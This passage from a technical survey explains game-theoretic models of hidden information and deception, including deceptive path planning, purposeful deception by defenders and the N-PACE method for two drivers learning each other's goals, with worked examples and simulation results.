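Milzman and Maity tried four versions of the game, with changes in effectiveness ranging from gradual to abrupt. In all of them, the best revelation time was partway through the game. The more abrupt the change, the closer the best time was to 5 and the more the evader gained from hiding. This makes sense because knowing the evader's type helps the pursuer most while the pursuer is still strong. Later, the pursuer can do little with that knowledge, and the evader has more to gain from its better axis.

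The result has important limits. The players commit to their strategies before the evader learns its type, and the evader may want to deviate once it knows. In the example, the evader starts ten times as far from the pursuer along one axis as along the other, so the two types may not value hiding equally. Milzman and Maity leave this question, and a full treatment with perfect Bayesian equilibrium, to future work. They also restrict the evader's strategies to avoid specifying what the pursuer would believe after an unexpected movement, and their search finds only candidates for an equilibrium. Finally, each type follows a single fixed policy, so the pursuer's belief can only stay the same or become certain. This excludes partial revelation, which was the best policy in the three-column game.

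### Paths that keep two goals open

A player can reveal part of its information by randomising. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg et al., 2025) studies an attacker that travels through a network to one of two goals while a defender tries to infer which. Whenever the attacker takes a step of length w, the defender adds w units of protection to one of the goals and can't move them later. The attacker wants as little protection as possible at its true goal. If the defender knew the goal, it would put all its protection there, and the attacker would take the shortest path and face protection equal to that path's length.

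Goal 1 is the goal with the higher prior probability. In equilibrium, the defender protects goal 1 with a probability equal to the attacker's new progress towards it, meaning how much closer the attacker gets than it has ever been, divided by the length of the step. For example, if a step of length 2 makes 1 unit of new progress, the defender protects goal 1 with probability ½. The expected protection added to goal 1 is then 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the new progress. Over a whole journey to goal 1, the expected protection adds up to the attacker's initial distance from it, whatever route the attacker takes.

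An attacker bound for goal 1 therefore gains nothing from a detour, but loses nothing either. One bound for goal 2 can gain a lot by first travelling towards goal 1 and drawing protection there. Its best path has up to three phases:

- At first it follows a shortest path to goal 1, and the defender protects only goal 1.
- It then makes partial progress or none towards goal 1, and the defender divides its protection at random.
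- Finally it heads for goal 2, and the defender protects only goal 2.

This would fail if attackers bound for goal 1 always took the shortest path, because the defender would then know that anyone taking the detour was bound for goal 2. So attackers bound for goal 1 sometimes take the detour too. With priors of 0.6 for goal 1 and 0.4 for goal 2, an attacker bound for goal 1 leaves for its goal after the first phase with probability ⅓ and after the second with probability ⅔. During the second phase, the two kinds of attacker are then equally likely (0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4), and the defender is willing to randomise. Only the attacker bound for goal 2, the less likely goal, benefits.

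On a 10 × 10 grid with these priors, the expected protection at the true goal was 11.4. An attacker bound for goal 1 faced 15, the same as if the defender had known its goal. This implies that an attacker bound for goal 2 faced only 6. When Rostobaya and colleagues replaced the defender with one that expects efficient motion, as observers do in the theory of legible motion, expected protection fell to 11. This probably understates how weak such a defender is, since the attacker didn't adjust its strategy to exploit that weakness.

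Deception was not always worthwhile. In one example, the attacker's best strategy was to go straight to its goal. On 20 × 20 grids, with 200 random maps at each obstacle density, the average gain from private information fell as obstacles became more common, but the gains spanned a wider range. Some obstacles make the routes to the two goals split early, while others keep them together for longer.

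### Deception as a means and as an aim

Earlier planners rewarded deception directly. One kind makes a path ambiguous by keeping the observer's probabilities for the two goals as close together as possible. Another exaggerates by moving towards the wrong goal to lower the observer's belief in the right one. Rostobaya and colleagues tested both on the 20 × 20 grids against the equilibrium defender. Both gained less than the equilibrium attacker, though ambiguity did better than exaggeration. Both planners score the observer's beliefs without accounting for whether those beliefs change what the defender does.

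In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) call the result "deception for the sake of deception" and contrast it with purposeful deception, which a player uses only when it improves the outcome. They reverse the roles, so the defender knows which of several assets is real and the attacker has to find it. The defender protects one asset per step while the attacker watches.

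In their example on a 4 × 4 grid, the real asset is asset 0 with probability 0.2 and asset 1 with probability 0.8. The defender gains 1 for each step in which it protects the real asset before the attacker arrives anywhere, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. In the first step, it protects asset 0 with probability 0.71 if that is the real asset and 0.16 if it isn't. If the attacker sees protection go to asset 0, Bayes' rule gives

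0.2 × 0.71 / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) ≈ 0.53

In the case Pan and colleagues analyse, the defender then keeps protecting asset 0 whichever asset is real, and the attacker's belief that asset 0 is real stays at 0.53 until the attacker has to choose a direction. If the attacker heads for asset 0, the defender gets −19 if that asset is real and 1 if it isn't. If the attacker heads for asset 1, the defender gets 4 if asset 0 is real and −25 if asset 1 is. At a belief of 0.53, both directions give the defender about −9.6 on average, so the attacker is indifferent. The defender has brought the belief to the point where the attacker's information no longer helps it choose, rather than to 0.5, where the attacker would be most uncertain.

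The defender's expected result is −16.68, which is 19% better than the −20.6 it would get if everyone knew the real asset. Deception helps the defender because it stops the attacker from adapting. A defender that always protected the real asset would also get −16.68 against the attacker's equilibrium strategy, but an attacker that expected this would identify the asset after one step and lower the result to −20.6.

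Pan and colleagues find these strategies with a pair of linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers solve efficiently. The programs grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the method suits short games. The example also provides little evidence about how much needless deception hurts a player, because always protecting the wrong asset gave −16.88 against the equilibrium attacker, only 0.2 worse than the best strategy. The grid comparisons by Rostobaya and colleagues provide better evidence of that harm.

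The weight ρ₂ rewards the informed player for correcting the observer's estimate, whether or not the correction changes what the observer does, and a reward for being misunderstood has the same weakness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that constant demonstration "could be excessive" and may harm the player's own task. In the earlier two-move example with b = 1 and θ = 1, a weight of 3 produced more clarity than the task justified. A weight of −3, which rewards B's error, is worse because A then plays 0 and its task cost is 2 instead of 0.20, although it gains nothing from confusing a partner that wants to help.

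When ρ₂ is zero, the informed player demonstrates or hides its goal only to the extent that its model predicts doing so will lower its task cost.

### Beyond zero-sum games

In the two-move game, unlike in a zero-sum game, hiding can change the sum of the players' costs. At b = ½, hiding raises A's cost by 175 and B's by 25. At b = −1, it lowers A's cost by 200 and raises B's by only 100.

Private information also can't hurt the informed player in Aumann and Maschler's zero-sum games. That player can always reveal everything and do as well as if the observer had known from the start, and the concave envelope is never below that value. In a general-sum game, an honest player may be unable to make itself believed, which is why A does worse in the revealing equilibrium at b = ½ than if B had known θ from the start.

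The calculations in all three recent models depend on the players' payoffs being opposed. Milzman and Maity choose the revelation time that maximises a single value, which measures one player's gain and the other's loss. Pan and colleagues' two linear programs give the same answer as each other because the payoffs are opposed. In a general-sum game, each player has its own value function, and several equilibria may give the players quite different results. The best revelation time for the informed player might then depend on which equilibrium the observer expects.

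Partial revelation also needs an extra condition. In a general-sum repeated game, the informed player can signal something about the version through its first few actions, after which both players follow an agreed pattern of play. According to Renault, the signal is credible only if, in each version, all the signals the player sends with positive probability give it the same payoff and no other signal gives it more. Otherwise the player would always send the most profitable signal, and the observer would stop believing it. Sorin notes that this condition can rule out cooperation that would benefit both players.

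In 1995, Simon and colleagues finally proved that such games always have an equilibrium. The payoffs can vary widely between equilibria. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* describes the possible payoffs geometrically when the players are patient but still value early rounds slightly more. Equilibria in which the informed player reveals its information in a limited number of steps can come arbitrarily close to any of these payoffs.

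## Two players who each hide a goal

When two drivers merge in real traffic, usually neither knows how much of a hurry the other is in. Each has to act on a guess about the other's goal while still learning it. The one-sided problem, where only one driver's goal is hidden, doesn't cover this case.

A variant of the two-move game shows what changes. A and B now have their own goals, θ_A and θ_B, and move at the same time, round after round. Each wants its move to be close to its own goal and also close to the other's move:

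- A pays (u − θ_A)² + (u − v)².
- B pays (v − θ_B)² + (v − u)².

A's best reply is halfway between θ_A and v, and B's is halfway between θ_B and u. With complete information, A therefore plays ⅔θ_A + ⅓θ_B and B plays ⅔θ_B + ⅓θ_A. Without complete information, A uses an estimate θ̂_B of B's goal, and B uses an estimate θ̂_A of A's goal. Then A plays ⅔θ_A + ⅓θ̂_B, and B plays ⅔θ_B + ⅓θ̂_A.

### Mistaking a learner for an expert

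Suppose both goals are 3. B has the right estimate of A's goal, but A thinks B's goal is 0, so A plays 2. If B assumes that A knows everyone's goals, as the planner of Le Cleac'h and colleagues does, B expects A to play 3 and takes the lower move as evidence that A's goal is below 3. With the gradient rule and a step size of 9/8, B corrects its estimate by ¾ of the prediction error, from 3 to 2.25. This makes B's estimate wrong, since A played low only because it had misjudged B's goal.

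Write e_A for the error θ̂_A − θ_A and e_B for the error θ̂_B − θ_B. If each player treats the other as fully informed, the errors after the next round are

e_A′ = ½e_A + ¼e_B

e_B′ = ½e_B + ¼e_A

The second term in each line is the effect of the other player's error. The errors shrink by only a quarter per round if they are equal, but by three quarters if they are equal and opposite, which is faster than if neither error affected the other. So the false assumption can slow learning or speed it up, depending on how the two errors compare in size and sign.

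In this game the errors always approach zero, because each move depends more on the player's own goal than on the other player's. The closer the two weights are, the longer this takes. If the cost of being apart counted nine times as much, the weights would be 10/19 and 9/19. With the step size adjusted to keep the first term at ½, equal errors would then shrink by only 5% per round. If a policy gave the other player's goal more weight than the player's own, equal errors would grow whatever the step size.

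Liu, Zhang and Tomizuka (2016) warned in *Who to Blame?* that learning rules that ignore other players' imperfect knowledge can make the whole system unstable. Soltanian and Zhang (2025) saw this happen in *PACE*, in simulations of a human and a machine sharing the steering of a car. Each had a single unknown cost weight, 2 for the human and 1 for the machine, and the initial guesses ranged from 0 to 10. When each treated the other as fully informed, 85% of 500 runs failed to converge to the true values, mostly those with large initial errors, and the steering could become unstable. When each accounted for the other's learning, every run reached at least 80% of the true values.

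An outside observer of two learners can make the same mistake. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* derives a lower bound on the prediction error of an observer who assumes the players know each other's goals. The bound depends on how much the players' ideas of the game differ, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the error.

### Tracking what the peer believes

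Soltanian and Zhang extended their method to nonlinear games in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, published in 2026. The new version is called N-PACE. Each player keeps an estimate of its peer's goal and also keeps track of what the peer currently believes about its own goal. At each step, A does the following:

1. It solves the game for its true goal θ_A and its estimate θ̂_B, using the approximation method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, and plays its own part of the solution.
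2. It solves the game again with θ̂_A in place of θ_A. The solution gives the action that A expects from B, and also the action that B expects from A.
3. It sees B's action and uses the prediction error to update θ̂_B.
4. It compares its own action with the one B expected, and applies B's update rule to work out B's new θ̂_A.

B does the same with the roles reversed. If each player knows the other's initial estimate and update rule, and both see every state and action, they hold the same pair of estimates throughout the game without exchanging messages.

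In the example, B now knows that A believes θ_B to be 0, so it predicts that A will play 2. A does, so B keeps its correct estimate.

The general case works the same way. Suppose A's policy has the form Mθ_A + S(θ̂_B), where M and S may also depend on the state. An N-PACE player in B's position predicts Mθ̂_A + S(θ̂_B), so S cancels when it subtracts the prediction from A's action. A player that treats A as an expert predicts Mθ̂_A + S(θ_B), so part of S remains. With the gradient rule, the two errors follow

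N-PACE: e_A′ = (I − αMᵀM)e_A + αMᵀw

Expert assumption: e_A′ = (I − αMᵀM)e_A + αMᵀCe_B + αMᵀw

Here w is noise in the observed action, and C measures how strongly A's action responds to A's estimate of θ_B. The equations for e_B have the same form. The cross term αMᵀCe_B causes the bias because it adds A's error about B to B's estimate of A. (The paper gives this term a minus sign, but its definition of C implies a plus. This doesn't affect the argument, because C can be positive or negative.) M can also depend on the estimates, and then its value differs between the two equations.

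Without noise, the N-PACE equation is the one Li and colleagues obtained for a single hidden goal under passive play. The table shows B's estimate in the example when A's goal is 3 and both estimates start at 0:

| Moves seen | Expert assumption, θ_B = 3 | Expert assumption, θ_B = −3 | N-PACE, either θ_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.81 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.95 | 2.63 |

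The expert assumption does better in the middle column by luck. With twice the step size, an N-PACE player would learn the goal from one move in both cases, while the error under the expert assumption would only halve each time.

Soltanian and Zhang prove that N-PACE converges for small enough step sizes. If the norm of M never exceeds L, and the smallest eigenvalue of the average of MᵀM is at least μ > 0, any step size α below 2μ/L⁴ works (4.5 in the example). The mean squared error then shrinks at every step until it reaches a floor set by the noise. They also state that the expert assumption can fail at every step size. They prove only that convergence isn't guaranteed, but a policy that gives the peer's goal more weight than the player's own, as described above, does make it fail.

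The proposition requires θ to enter the costs only through terms that are linear in the state and actions. This allows a hidden target but not a hidden weight such as aggressiveness, which the players have to learn in both driving studies below.

Also, N-PACE removes the false assumption only from the learning, so in step 1 A still plans as though B knew θ_A. Suppose θ_A is 3, θ_B is 0 and both estimates are 0. A plays 2, which is the best reply if B plays 1. But in step 2 A predicts that B will play 0, and the best reply to that is 1.5.

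### A penalty for being misunderstood

N-PACE players learn from each other's actions but don't try to make their own actions informative. To encourage them to do so, Soltanian and Zhang add η‖θ̂_A − θ_A‖² to A's cost at every step, and the equivalent term to B's. The added term is Li and colleagues' demonstration cost, with η in place of ρ₂.

Ideally, A would plan its actions over the whole game while accounting for both players' learning. But each update requires solving another game, which makes such planning too slow for real-time use. Soltanian and Zhang therefore look only one update ahead. If J is A's task cost over the rest of the game, A minimises

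J + η‖θ̂_A′ − θ_A‖²

where θ̂_A′ is B's estimate after it sees A's next action.

With this shortcut, J leaves out the peer's later reactions to its new estimate, which the plans of Li and colleagues include. A player therefore has no reason to influence that estimate at η = 0, and any incentive to be clear comes from η. The player also can't discover when teaching would bring a net benefit or what it could gain from misrepresentation.

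Soltanian and Zhang's Lemma 1 states that a larger η never increases the error after the next update. Hold the state, the peer's action and both current estimates fixed. For an action a, let C(a) be the task cost and E(a) the squared error after the update. (This C is unrelated to the matrix above.) Take two weights η₁ < η₂, and let a₁ and a₂ be the best actions for them. Since each action is at least as good as the other under its own weight,

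C(a₂) + η₂E(a₂) ≤ C(a₁) + η₂E(a₁)

C(a₁) + η₁E(a₁) ≤ C(a₂) + η₁E(a₂)

Adding the two lines cancels the task costs and leaves (η₂ − η₁)(E(a₂) − E(a₁)) ≤ 0. Since η₂ − η₁ is positive, E(a₂) can't be larger than E(a₁). The proof doesn't use the form of the update rule, so the lemma holds for any rule.

The paper follows this with a corollary titled "Intent communication never hurts". It covers only the estimation error. As in the one-sided problem, a larger weight can never lower the planned task cost, since the second inequality implies that C(a₁) ≤ C(a₂). In the example with θ_A = 3, θ_B = 0 and both estimates at 0, A plans for B to play 1:

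| η | A plays | B's next estimate | A's planned task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.44 | 1.83 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 2.61 | 6.35 |

The corollary also guarantees that the error strictly falls once η is large enough, provided no action minimises both the task cost and the error. A sufficient η is the extra task cost of the clearest action divided by the amount it reduces the error. In the example, the clearest action is 4, which raises the task cost by 8 and reduces the squared error by 2.25, so any η above about 3.6 is enough. This bound is cautious, since the table shows an improvement at η = 1.

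The lemma compares actions from the same starting point. Over a whole game, different values of η lead to different states and estimates, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that a larger η gives a smaller error ten steps later.

### Two cars at an intersection

Soltanian and Zhang tested the method in simulations of two cars whose paths cross. Each car controls only its own acceleration, and its cost depends on its distance from a point beyond the intersection, its speed, its acceleration and its closeness to the other car. The hidden parameter is the weight on closeness, and a low weight makes the car aggressive. They drew 300 random pairs of weights and ran every method on each pair for five simulated seconds.

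| Method | Failure rate | Average control effort (m/s²) | Average time to cross (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete information | 0% | 5.00 | 1.497 |
| Each treats the other as an expert | 4.33% | 4.92 | 1.593 |
| N-PACE | 1.33% | 4.86 | 1.599 |
| N-PACE, η = 0.1 | 0.33% | 5.42 | 1.521 |
| N-PACE, η = 1 | 0% | 5.44 | 1.499 |
| N-PACE, η = 10 | 0% | 5.45 | 1.489 |
| Worst-case planner | 0.66% | 6.23 | 1.651 |

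The failures are collisions. Treating the other car as an expert led to 13, and N-PACE reduced this to 4, a difference that is probably not due to chance. N-PACE, its signalling versions and the worst-case planner each had between 0 and 4 collisions, and differences that small could be due to chance. Even with no collisions in 300 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

Signalling had a clearer effect on the other two measures. With η = 1, the cars crossed 6% faster than under plain N-PACE, almost as fast as with complete information, but control effort rose by 12%. The worst-case planner assumes that the other car has whichever weight would be worst for the planner, instead of learning the actual weight. This caution made it the slowest method and the one that used the most control effort.

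Most of the change came with the first small weight. Raising η from 0 to 0.1 increased control effort by 0.56, and raising it from 0.1 to 10 added only 0.03 more. The estimation error fell as η increased, consistent with the lemma. The comparison doesn't include the cars' total task costs, so it can't show whether signalling was worth the effort in terms of those costs. Both cars also used the same method in every run, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when only one of them signals, which would matter to a selfish driver.

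In a second study, a human and an autopilot land a lunar module together. The human controls the angle and knows only the horizontal position of the landing site, while the autopilot controls the thrust and knows only the vertical position. Both players therefore have something to learn, unlike in the lander experiment of Li and colleagues. When the players treated each other as experts, their estimates overshot and the module missed the site. With N-PACE, it landed closer to the site and both players had lower costs. The study covered a single scenario in which the players' costs differed only in whose effort they counted, so it provides little evidence about players in conflict.

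### When the model of the peer is wrong

N-PACE depends on each player knowing what the other believed at the start. Soltanian and Zhang varied this in a lane-merging simulation, with aggressiveness weights from 0 (most aggressive) to 100 (least aggressive). Each driver initially assumed that the other's weight was 100. The true weights were 5 for the blue car, which was already in the lane, and 80 for the red car, which was merging.

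In 50 runs, each driver started with a wrong idea of the other's initial estimate, off by up to 70% in either direction. Every run still converged to the true weights and did better than the expert assumption. With larger errors, the estimates began to show signs of diverging. In another 50 runs, each driver was wrong by up to 55% about the initial variance of the other's belief, and so about how fast the other would learn. These runs also converged.

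Treating a peer as an expert amounts to running N-PACE from one particular wrong initial estimate. If B starts out believing that A's estimate of θ_B is already correct, B's actions always match what it thinks A expects. B then never revises that belief, which is the expert assumption. The difference between the two is therefore smaller than Soltanian and Zhang suggest when they argue that a wrong initial estimate tends to fade as the players learn, whereas the expert assumption builds a lasting bias into the method.

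In the example with two goals, any mistake about the peer's initial estimate follows the same equations as the errors under the expert assumption. If m_A is the gap between B's estimate of θ_A and what A thinks that estimate is, and m_B is the equivalent gap for θ_B, then m_A′ = ½m_A + ¼m_B. These gaps fade in games where players who treated each other as experts would eventually learn the truth, and grow in games where they wouldn't. N-PACE is still better than the expert assumption when the players have a good idea of each other's initial estimates, because the gaps then start small. In the merging test, the expert assumption corresponds to a 95% error for the blue car, which is beyond the tested range, but only a 20% error for the red car.

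All of these tests used the same form of update rule. Each player knew that form and was wrong only about the starting values. Soltanian and Zhang suggest fitting the rule to data when the peer is a person, as Tian and colleagues did, but they ran all their own tests in simulation, including those with a "human" player. They also note that the method requires a lot of computation when there are many players.

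Machine learning researchers have studied what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer that infers a learner's reward from successive changes in its policy, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learner's step size. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume only that the learner's average regret goes to zero over time, and prove that an observer can then learn which action is best but not the full reward. In opponent shaping, players also try to steer each other's learning, but they influence policies rather than estimates of a hidden goal. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, had each player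 maximise its return after the other's next learning step, which required it to assume a learning rule for the other. Two such players learned to reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners usually ended up defecting. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, dropped that assumption by training players against a wide variety of opponents. The players learned to adapt within a single game, which made them vulnerable to extortion. When two players that had learned to extort continued training against each other, their attempts to exploit each other led them to cooperate.
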